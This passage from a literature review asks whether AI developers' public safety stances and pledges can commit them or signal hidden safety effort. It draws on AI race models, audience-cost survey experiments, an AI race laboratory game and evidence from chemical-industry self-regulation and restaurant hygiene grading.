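With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh show that a leader who slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. Both developers would prefer that they both slow down, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down itself.

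In the middle range, the prospect of a race sustains pacing. Each developer paces as long as the other does and races forever once the other stops. A public stance might help in a way the electoral model does not consider. If each developer would pace when it expected the other to, a public statement in favour of pacing could create that expectation without requiring the developer to give anything up. This is an inference, since Fudenberg and Koh do not model announcements, and it concerns speed rather than hidden safety effort.

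The threat works less well when developers can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a new model only when its developer deploys it, some time after building it. A developer that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the safe level, pacing is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it immediately and 0.417 if the rival reacts only after a very long lag. Pacing therefore breaks down once the lag is long enough. If the hazard were at least 1, cheating would not be worth more than pacing at any lag.

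Developers may therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by hosting an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In this model, more complete evaluation always helps, whereas an extreme position in the electoral model helps only when evaluation is incomplete. *Strategic Preemption*, however, finds that verification slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

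In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same rate whatever the developers do, so the evaluator has to observe how capable the AI systems are but not the developers' safety work. Their theory thus explains how developers might restrain their speed without outside enforcement, but not how they might convince anyone that they are working on safeguards.

### Laws and pledges as commitment devices

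In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the law itself is the commitment device. A general-purpose developer builds a model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and adding x units costs a company x². Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it.

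| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the specialist | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 for the developer, 1.6 for the specialist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The weak rule on the specialist backfires because the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which is legally required to do it. The two stronger minimums make both companies better off. Each would have liked to promise 0.8 if the other did the same, but neither would have kept that promise without the law.

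A developer could therefore support regulation because it wants to be bound by the law. But the commitment would come from the law, so supporting a bill that fails would not commit the developer to anything. Laufer and colleagues also assume that the regulator can see the level of safety and punish any shortfall, so their model leaves out the problem of hidden effort.

Pledges with penalties can have a similar effect without binding everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which working safely is slower and costs more, while working unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. With the paper's main parameters and a 50% chance of disaster, two safe developers earn about 51 each per round, and two unsafe developers earn about 39 each. When an unsafe developer faces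 a safe one, the unsafe developer earns about 76 and the safe one earns less than 1.

In one model, two developers can agree before the race to work safely. Some developers pledge and keep their word, some pledge and then cheat, some refuse to pledge, and some work safely without pledging. Some of those that keep their word also punish cheats. Developers copy strategies that earn more. Punishment slows the cheat. An unsafe developer moves at a speed of 1.5 and a safe one at 1, so a penalty of 1 reduces the cheat's speed to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest developer by 0.3, it still moves at 0.7 and stays ahead.

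Han and colleagues find that voluntary commitments backed by sanctions, whether from the other developer or from an institution, lead to socially beneficial outcomes throughout the short races they study. Developers that refuse to pledge face no penalty. This is an advantage when the risk is low and faster development benefits society, because penalizing every unsafe developer would discourage it.

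This resembles the charge of hypocrisy against a careless developer that has campaigned for testing. But the model assumes that partners discover unsafe work and that the penalty follows. It also concerns pledges about a developer's own conduct. For it to apply to a policy position, outsiders would have to punish an advocate of regulation for careless work that the advocate never promised to avoid.

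### Whether customers reward safety

All of this matters to an audience only if it cares about safety. Tsoy gives some reason to think that business customers do. If a travel agency's chatbot gives clients bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, but the model supplier's may not. The supplier still has a reason to invest in safety, because the agency will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

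Competition also generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer model lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues describe, and attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. Strict minimum standards can still reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

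If customers could not see the supplier's investment, however, the supplier would have the same problem as the developer whose promise nobody could check. An agency also gains little by paying for protection against a catastrophe that another company's model might cause anyway.

### What a combined model would need

The models differ in where the commitment comes from and in who can see safety effort:

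| Model | What the commitment is | Why it holds | Whether others see safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrillo and Castanheira | An unpopular position | Derived: mediocre work becomes worthless | Only its result, and only sometimes |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More safety, less speed | Assumed | Rivals must at least believe in it |
| Gan | A lower research share | Assumed | Not a choice in the main model |
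| Fudenberg and Koh | Pacing | Derived: the rival would race in response | Not a choice; capabilities may be hidden |
| Laufer and colleagues | Legal minimum standards | Assumed: the regulator enforces them | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | A pledge to work safely | Assumed: cheats face penalties | Yes, as the race goes on |
| Tsoy | None | – | Yes, before customers agree on a fee |

In none of the AI models does an audience infer hidden safety effort from a policy stance. A model that joined the two would have to let each developer choose a stance, a safety effort and a speed. The value of a safety effort to the developer could then have three parts:

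pG + hV + ℓF

An evaluator reveals the state of the safeguards with probability p, in which case the effort can be expected to win G in business. The effort reduces the risk of catastrophe by h, and the developer would lose V in a catastrophe. A safety law passes with probability ℓ, and F is the expected penalty that the effort would avoid.

A stance commits the developer only if it raises this sum. It could raise G by making mediocre safeguards useless against a more popular rival, as in the electoral model. It could raise V by slowing rivals, which would improve the developer's chance at the prize. It could raise ℓ if it influenced a legislature. But it could also lower G by attracting customers who agreed with the stance so strongly that they no longer cared about a bad verdict.

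The model would also need evaluators who examine developers separately and to whom a developer can refuse access. It would need a reason why a developer doesn't drop its stance after winning over the audience, and why rivals don't copy the stance.

Even complete information about a developer's safety effort would not show how much that effort reduces the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces this risk. The paper also lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce various limits. A minimum share of computing power for safety requires knowing how the developer classifies its computing, and a ceiling on monthly risk requires outside assessors to estimate that risk. A developer that asked for either rule to bind itself would still depend on someone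 being able to see inside the company.

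## What experiments show about broken promises and costly signals

Whether a public stance works as a commitment or a signal depends on how outsiders react when a developer takes it, drops it or fails to honor it. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have studied similar reactions in surveys and laboratory games. Their subjects were mostly citizens judging a leader or strangers judging each other, rather than businesses choosing a supplier.

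### The price of an empty threat

An "audience cost" is the approval a leader loses at home by making a public threat and then backing down. Audience costs are hard to measure from the historical record because leaders who expect a severe backlash avoid making threats they might have to drop, so the largest costs rarely appear. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) avoided this problem by describing imaginary crises to survey respondents and varying what the president did.

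Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, reports one of these experiments, conducted in 2004 with a representative sample of 1,127 American adults. Everyone read that a country had invaded its neighbour and eventually taken it over. In half of the versions the president stayed out of the conflict, and in the other half he threatened to use force but did nothing. Of those who read that he stayed out, 33% disapproved of how he had handled the situation, compared with 49% of those who read about the empty threat. The audience cost was 16 percentage points (95% credible interval 10 to 22). The outcome can't explain this difference, because the invasion succeeded in both versions.

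A leader may back down even if it means losing 16 points of approval. In Tomz's model, a threat is credible only if the leader would rather fight than face the reaction to a retreat. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), object that Tomz measured the approval a leader loses by retreating but did not compare it with the approval lost by going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. To judge a developer's stance, we would likewise need to know both how much goodwill the company would lose by dropping its support for a slowdown and how much business it would lose by keeping it.

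Survey respondents also give up nothing by expressing disapproval. A customer who leaves a developer over a broken promise has to give up a product it chose and pay to switch to another, so fewer customers would probably leave than would express disapproval.

The prospect of a backlash restrains only leaders who expect one. In 2006 Tomz and three students interviewed British members of parliament, 47 of whom took part in a similar experiment about a prime minister. Of those who heard about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who heard that the prime minister had stayed out. The gap was 44 points, but the sample was small and the interval runs from 19 to 66. Slightly less than half of the American respondents had disapproved of the empty threat. Comparing samples from two countries is rough, but politicians may expect a stronger reaction than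 they would get. Fear of a backlash would commit a leader equally well even if it was exaggerated.

Tomz also asked the members whether a democratic leader or a dictator was more likely to lose power by backing down. Only 46% chose the democrat, while 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. Some pointed out that a dictator cannot share the blame and depends on an image of strength. By analogy, a developer that has built its brand on safety might lose more by backing down than one that had only signed an industry letter with a dozen competitors.

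### Disliking the retreat and disliking the threat

One of the presidents in Tomz's two versions had made a threat and backed down from it, while the other had done neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that a president can lose approval both for making the threat and for backing down. Some people dislike inconsistency, while others dislike the threat of force itself, which imposes what the paper calls a belligerence cost. The results of an experiment designed to separate the two suggest that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

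Only the dislike of inconsistency gives a leader a reason to keep his word. Suppose that 6 of Tomz's 16 points came from people who dislike threats. The president would lose those 6 points as soon as he made the threat and could not recover them by carrying it out, so they would be a sunk cost, like the position cost of an unpopular stance. Only the other 10 would depend on what he did next.

People also differ in what they object to. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018) finds that hawks worry about the damage that inconsistency does to a country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about the damage from belligerence and intervention. A developer's audiences might divide in a similar way if it stopped supporting regulation, with its safety researchers angry and its commercial customers relieved.

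This is a particular problem for the electoral model, because a developer that retreats from an extreme position moves closer to what the audience wants. The stance can bind the developer only if the audience resents the inconsistency more than it welcomes the new position.

### Broken promises and good excuses

A call for restraint in AI development is closer to a promise to stay out of a war than to a threat to start one. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that tested both. It randomly assigned 2,226 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to six versions of the invasion story. The president either promised to stay out or threatened to send troops, and then kept his word, broke it, or broke it after receiving new information about what was in the country's interest. The table shows the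 percentage of respondents who approved of how he handled the situation.

| President's first statement | No troops | No troops after new information | Troops | Troops after new information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | 51 | – | 41 | 51 |
| Threatened to send troops | 29 | 65 | 53 | – |

Levy and colleagues measured the penalty for inconsistency by comparing presidents who made the same final decision. Among presidents who sent no troops, approval was 22 points lower for those who had threatened to send them. Among presidents who sent troops, it was 12 points lower for those who had promised to stay out.

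After a president threatened to send troops, sending them was 24 points more popular than not sending them. After he promised to stay out, not sending them was 10 points more popular. His statement therefore changed which action earned him more approval, which is what a commitment device is supposed to do. However, everyone can see whether a president sends troops. A developer's audience could punish a visible policy reversal in the same way, but it could not punish a neglected safeguard that it never discovered.

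Presidents gained no approval by keeping their word when new information justified breaking it. A president who dropped his threat after learning that intervention was not in the country's interest had an approval rating of 65%, 12 points higher than one who carried it out. Breaking a promise to stay out was no less popular than keeping it if new information justified the change. The respondents who read about the new information also read that military experts agreed with the decision. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty for breaking a commitment.

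A developer that wanted to abandon its call for a slowdown could easily find a reason, such as a rival's progress or a flaw in the proposed law. Its audience might be less forgiving than the respondents, who read about the new information as a fact and did not have to trust the president's account of it. Outside experts could help the developer retreat by confirming its reason, even if they had originally made its stance more credible.

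The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a replication from July and August 2021. Respondents again punished a president who dropped a threat, but their support for a president who intervened after promising to stay out was as high as for one who had been consistent. The preprint suggests that the penalty may depend on the time or context. The second result is more relevant to a developer that calls for restraint and later speeds up.

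It is also unclear why people punish inconsistency. Tomz's original article offers preliminary evidence that they care about the international reputation of the country or its leader. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions the evidence that voters want to protect the nation's reputation. Levy and colleagues find that respondents mainly cared whether other countries would believe future American threats and promises, while the president's competence and the country's wider reputation mattered less consistently.

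When we apply these results to companies, employees and shareholders are comparable to citizens because they have to live with their company's reputation, as citizens do with their country's. Customers don't, so they may care less if a developer loses credibility with governments or rivals. But they would have their own reason to react if they thought a developer that reversed its policy was also likely to break its promises to them. A survey in which business customers read about an AI company that had kept or dropped a safety pledge would test this more directly than a scenario about an invasion.

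### What people infer from public condemnation

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues ran five studies in which people judged fictional characters. Participants thought a character who condemned a kind of misconduct was less likely to engage in it. They found the condemnation more convincing than a direct claim to behave well.

If the same is true of companies, a developer that publicly criticizes the release of untested models could earn more trust than one that only says it tests its own. But the characters in these studies gave up nothing by condemning others, so the result shows how an audience might react to a stance, not that the audience would be right to trust it.

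Jordan and colleagues also found that people judged hypocrites more harshly than characters who lied directly about their own conduct. This supports the earlier assumption that a developer caught neglecting its safeguards loses more if it has campaigned for mandatory testing, but we can't use it to estimate the additional financial loss.

The extra penalty disappeared when characters admitted to the practice they condemned. People did not think badly of these characters, but they still thought badly of those who admitted only to unrelated misconduct. This gives developers an easy way to avoid the penalty. A company can call for regulation on the grounds that competition forces everybody, itself included, to cut corners. Because it has admitted to the behaviour it condemns, a later discovery of poor safeguards would not expose it as a hypocrite. A charge of hypocrisy is more likely to discipline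 a developer that claims to meet the standards it wants the law to impose on others.

These studies used fictional characters, so they could not show whether people who condemn misconduct behave better. An earlier paper by Jordan and other colleagues, *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016), used games with real money. Participants could pay to punish somebody who had been selfish towards a third person. Others then decided how much money to entrust to these participants. Those who had punished were entrusted with more money, and returned more of it, than those who had not.

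In another version, participants could also help directly. They then punished less often, and punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness. Others relied on it less when judging punishers, and it was less predictive of how punishers actually behaved. Helping was a strong and reliable sign. This resembles the theory of grades, in which better outside information makes a costly signal less useful. If developers could demonstrate careful work more directly, we should expect to learn less about them from their policy positions.

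The punishers may have been more trustworthy from the start, in which case punishing showed their trustworthiness without changing their behaviour. To test whether public stances work as commitments, an experimenter would have to assign the stances at random and measure how hard people worked when nobody could see them. Neither these studies nor the surveys about presidents did that.

### Signalling for money

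Laboratory experiments based on Spence's job-market model test whether people send and interpret costly signals as the theory predicts. In *Job-market signaling and screening* (2008), Dorothea Kübler, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann had some participants play workers, who could invest in education, and others play employers, who bid for them. The more efficient workers invested more often, and employers offered higher wages to those who had invested. Investment separated more efficient workers from less efficient ones strongly but not perfectly.

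The experimenters built the single-crossing condition into the rules, so the results cannot tell us whether a policy stance satisfies it.

Additional information can change who sends a signal. Feltovich and colleagues tested their theory of countersignalling in the laboratory. When receivers had some noisy information about the senders, participants could learn to play the equilibrium in which medium types signal and the best types do not, but they needed repeated play with feedback to learn it. Developers rarely take major policy positions, and their customers may never find out how good the safeguards were, so both sides have much less opportunity to learn what silence means.

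The type of cost also matters. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) adds two kinds of cost to the sunk costs and tied hands that Fearon described. A sender pays instalment costs later, whatever it does. It pays reducible costs at once but can recover some of them by following through. The cost of building a testing laboratory is partly reducible, because a developer that goes on to test its models carefully gets some use out of the building. The laboratory is therefore less wasteful for a developer that intends to test, so building it can reveal that intention. Testifying in favour of a testing law has no similar use inside the company.

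### An AI race in the laboratory

One experiment, reported in Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, uses the language of AI development to test behaviour under competitive pressure. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They could not make public statements, so the experiment does not test the effect of public stances. Safety effort was also observable, because participants learned what their opponent had done after every round.

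A safe choice moved a participant forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the payoffs in full. An unsafe choice earned 1.4 points more per round than a safe one, whatever the opponent did, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But the winner could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The experimenters varied only this maximum.

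These rules strongly reward a small lead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both participants always choose the safe option, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe choice, that participant wins 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them all, for an expected 99.4. The other gets 8.6.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either of their two preregistered hypotheses. They expected participants to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was higher, but found no difference between 60% and 90%. They also expected participants' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, to predict these choices, but it did not.

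The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their opponents' choices. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each developer may pace itself as long as its rival does.

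The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both participants had just chosen safely, each step of a lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). In a similar model that left out participants' first choices, the effect was not significant (p = 0.113). It also depended on the participant's own previous choice, and the estimates imply that after an unsafe one, being further ahead no longer made another unsafe choice less likely.

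The payoffs offer a simple explanation for why participants who were behind might take more risks. Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who no longer expected to catch up could earn an extra 1.4 points per round from unsafe development at no risk. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as a fear of falling behind, but the incentive would exist even without that fear. Real developers that fall behind lack this protection, because a catastrophe could destroy their profits too.

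Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. The experiment gives limited support for this because every participant faced a single opponent under the same competitive rules. It shows how behaviour varied within a race, but not what would have happened with less competition.

Pham and colleagues had language models play the game, including versions with three to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and the patterns differed between models. The models often recalled the rules well but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs, and equivalent descriptions of the game sometimes led to different choices. The researchers do not treat the models as replacements for human participants. Simulated players are therefore a poor way to learn how people who run AI companies would respond to a rival's public stance.

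## Evidence from elections and from industries with hidden safety or environmental effort

Experiments can assign a stance at random, but they are short and little is at stake in them. Records from elections and regulated industries cover years of real votes and pollution. These records are harder to interpret because candidates and companies chose their own positions, often for reasons related to how good or bad they already were.

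### Position and perceived quality in elections

In Carrillo and Castanheira's model, a good platform is worth the same extra amount to the median voter wherever the candidate stands. Surveys cast some doubt on this. Gouret, Hollard and Rossignol (2011), in *An empirical analysis of valence in electoral competition*, used a large survey from before the 2007 French presidential election to compare several models of how voters combine policy with valence. The existing models fitted the answers poorly, so they proposed a new one, intensity valence, which treats valence as a candidate's ability to carry out what he announces. A voter's utility is then

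λ(K − d)

where d is the distance between her preferred policy and the candidate's, λ is his ability, and K is the distance beyond which she would rather he were less able. If K is 3, raising λ from 1 to 2 lifts the utility of a voter at distance 1 from 2 to 4, but lowers that of a voter at distance 4 from −1 to −2.

*Empirical foundation of valence using Aldrich-McKelvey scaling* (Gouret, 2019) repeats the exercise with a 2004 American survey in which respondents rated George W. Bush, John Kerry and Ralph Nader on a 100-point scale. A line for each candidate shows how ratings fall with distance. The three lines would coincide if valence did not matter, be parallel if it were a fixed bonus, and all cross at distance K under intensity valence. The test needs a third candidate because any two lines that are not parallel cross at some point. Only intensity valence passed this test. The fitted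 model gave Bush 51.8% of the vote if Nader's supporters voted strategically and 50.9% if they voted sincerely. He actually won 50.73%.

If voters do think this way, a candidate's hard work loses value to the median voter as he moves away from her. In the earlier worked example, the uninformed voter trusted the extremist as long as quality kept at least about 67% of its value at his position. Under intensity valence, with the same position cost, that would hold only if he stood within a third of K of her position. This is another reason to apply the theory only to mildly unpopular positions. The problem may be smaller for AI developers, because a customer who dislikes a company's campaign for a licensing law has no reason to want its safeguards to fail.

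Studies that ask people to judge quality have a further weakness. Gouret cites work by Zakharova and Warwick, who found that people rate a party's valence lower the further its positions are from their own. An extreme party could work harder than its rivals and still be rated lower. Similarly, a survey asking customers how safe a developer is would partly measure whether they agree with its politics. Other researchers Gouret cites did not observe hidden effort either, but used incumbency as a stand-in for quality or asked local experts about candidates in the 2006 House of Representatives elections.

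None of this work tests the predicted hump, in which candidates move apart only at intermediate reveal probabilities. The French and American surveys each cover one election, so they cannot be used to compare contests in which voters had very different chances of learning the candidates' quality. A test would need many contests with different amounts of press coverage, and would check whether candidates stood closest together where coverage was thinnest and where it was fullest. A correlation between extremity and perceived quality would not be enough to test the prediction. The citation index CitEc lists dozens of works that cite *Information and strategic political polarization*, but none has a title that indicates a test of the hump.

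Some evidence suggests that competition affects quality. In *Competing on Good Politicians*, Galasso and Nannicini (2010) found that Italian parties place their better candidates in the most contestable districts. This is selection by type, since the parties were choosing among people of different quality. We can't infer from this result whether a given candidate works harder when the race is close.

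### What the chemical industry pledged

Industrial pollution is a better test of hidden effort because some countries require factories to report it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Similar programmes had started elsewhere a few years earlier, and according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions by 2000.

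Every member of the association had to join. Members pledged to follow ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, product handling by suppliers and customers, and emergency planning with local communities. They specified practices but not the results a company should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper.

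Each member assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the report, with no outside check required. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote, about a decade after the programme began. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the electoral model's terms, members took a public stance with a low reveal probability.

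### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

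King and Lenox weighted each chemical's emissions by toxicity, because a simple total would count a pound of a highly toxic chemical the same as a pound of a mild one. They took the weights from the federal rules on accidental spills, which require a company to act after releasing one pound of a highly toxic substance such as arsenic, but only after 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. One pound of arsenic therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

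Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they tended to work in more polluting lines of business. Larger companies, better-known ones and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to belong. These companies had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

The programme did not make members improve faster. In the main analysis, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did, even after allowing for the fact that dirty companies generally improved faster than clean ones. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade and made faster progress after 1990, but members did not speed up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had the most effect on companies outside it, by drawing public attention to them.

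The study by King and Lenox is fairly good evidence that members did not clean up faster because of the programme, but it does not show that membership made companies worse. When they compared each company only with itself, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The codes cover more than emissions, and the study did not measure worker accidents or spills.

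King and Lenox suggest as an explanation that a common code can hide differences between companies that would have responded to public pressure in different ways. It can also protect a company accused of causing damage, because the company can point to its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. Membership of Responsible Care may therefore have made poor work less damaging to a company, whereas a commitment device has to make it more damaging.

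### Outside checks and real compliance

King and Lenox concluded that programmes like Responsible Care may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which is backed by a government regulator and through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

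The chemical industry later moved in this direction. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the criticism by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised Responsible Care for its mandatory compliance and auditing. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King's look back on this research, lists third-party checks among the features of more successful programmes. These accounts establish that the rules became stricter, but they are not evidence that emissions fell faster as a result. The verification the industry announced in 2002 was for security.

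Certification alone may not ensure full compliance. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that independent bodies had certified as meeting International Organization for Standardization standards. The companies still chose how far to comply in practice, depending partly on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected customers to impose. This is close to the incentive in the models, where effort is worthwhile only if the audience may find out about it and would act on what it learned.

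Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, examined when commitments to self-regulate led to better compliance at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

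*The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, a strategy+business summary of an earlier paper by the same two researchers, describes a similar divide. Self-policing can help companies with good records but is unlikely to improve those with a history of violations. The commitment therefore seems to work best as a sign that a company was already careful, since those are mostly the companies that keep it. An audience that already knew a company's record would learn less from its pledge.

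### Restaurant grades and a disputed success

Los Angeles County raised the reveal probability for restaurants by having them display inspection grades in their windows. Health inspectors had long visited restaurants, but few customers knew the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and a month later the county voted to introduce the grade cards. The rule took effect in January 1998, although some cities within the county made display compulsory only later.

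Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness also fell by 20%. The fall in admissions was the most important evidence that restaurants had become cleaner, because scores could also have risen if inspectors had become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business.

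Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the fall in admissions probably had another cause. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state just before the period that Jin and Leslie studied, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell throughout the region. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, followed almost the same path as Los Angeles:

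| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grade cards in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, where no county changed its grading rules in those years, and found an "effect" of about the same size.

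Jin and Leslie replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and Northern California. They accepted that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of the grade cards might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this explanation implausible. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, which inspectors visited once or twice a year, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually. Instead, the supposed effect appeared across ten counties in the first quarter of 1998. With two more years of earlier data, illness in Northern California had also not followed the same trend before the cards, so the region no longer looked like a fair comparison.

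The critics are more convincing. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so it remains likely that customers responded to the grades. But without the finding that illness fell, it is harder to rule out that lenient inspectors account for part of the rise in scores.

Later evidence from San Francisco also suggests that customers respond. Dai and Luca (2020), in *Digitizing Disclosure*, studied the effects of displaying official hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. According to a summary of an earlier version of the paper, posting the scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second one, which suggests that they put more effort into hygiene.

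Hygiene also varied before customers could see any grades. In an article in Choices, Jin and Leslie report that chain restaurants were cleaner on average than independent ones, as we would expect if chains had reputations to protect. Franchised branches, whose owners share a brand with many others, tended to be less clean than branches the chain owned. Members of Responsible Care were in a similar position to franchisees, because each benefited from a shared reputation but bore only part of the loss from damaging it.

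### Who takes a stance in the first place

All these studies face selection bias, which arises when those who take a stance already differ from those who do not. Suppose dirty plants emit 100 units and clean ones 50, and 80% of a programme's members are dirty but only 20% of non-members are. Members then emit 90 on average and non-members 60. If the programme cuts every member's emissions by a tenth, members still emit 81 on average. Anyone who compared the two groups afterwards would wrongly conclude that membership increases emissions.

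Comparing changes instead of levels avoids this mistake but allows another. Suppose the programme does nothing, and dirty plants cut their emissions by a tenth anyway because they have easy improvements left to make. Members' emissions then fall from 90 to 82, or about 9%, and non-members' from 60 to 58, or about 3%, so the programme appears to work. A comparison of changes is sound only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the programme, and this condition did not hold in Los Angeles because of the salmonella outbreak.

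The bias can therefore run in either direction. Responsible Care attracted companies that were dirtier than their peers, but facilities with good records are more likely to follow through on a commitment to self-regulate. Whole industries also self-select. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. AI developers that campaign for regulation may turn out to have better safeguards than the rest because their leaders cared more about safety all along, or worse ones because they started campaigning when they were already in trouble.

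Random assignment would remove the bias, and Handan-Nader and Ho helped design a randomized trial of restaurant grades with the health department of Seattle and King County. This method can't be used to study companies' campaigns for a law, because no one can randomly assign which companies will campaign.

### Joining a programme and campaigning for a law

The industrial evidence also concerns promises about a company's own conduct rather than public positions on policy. A company can make such promises while opposing regulation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association began as a way to protect its members from harmful regulation, and Chemical Processing mentions the view that Responsible Care started as an attempt to prevent a large number of new rules after Bhopal.

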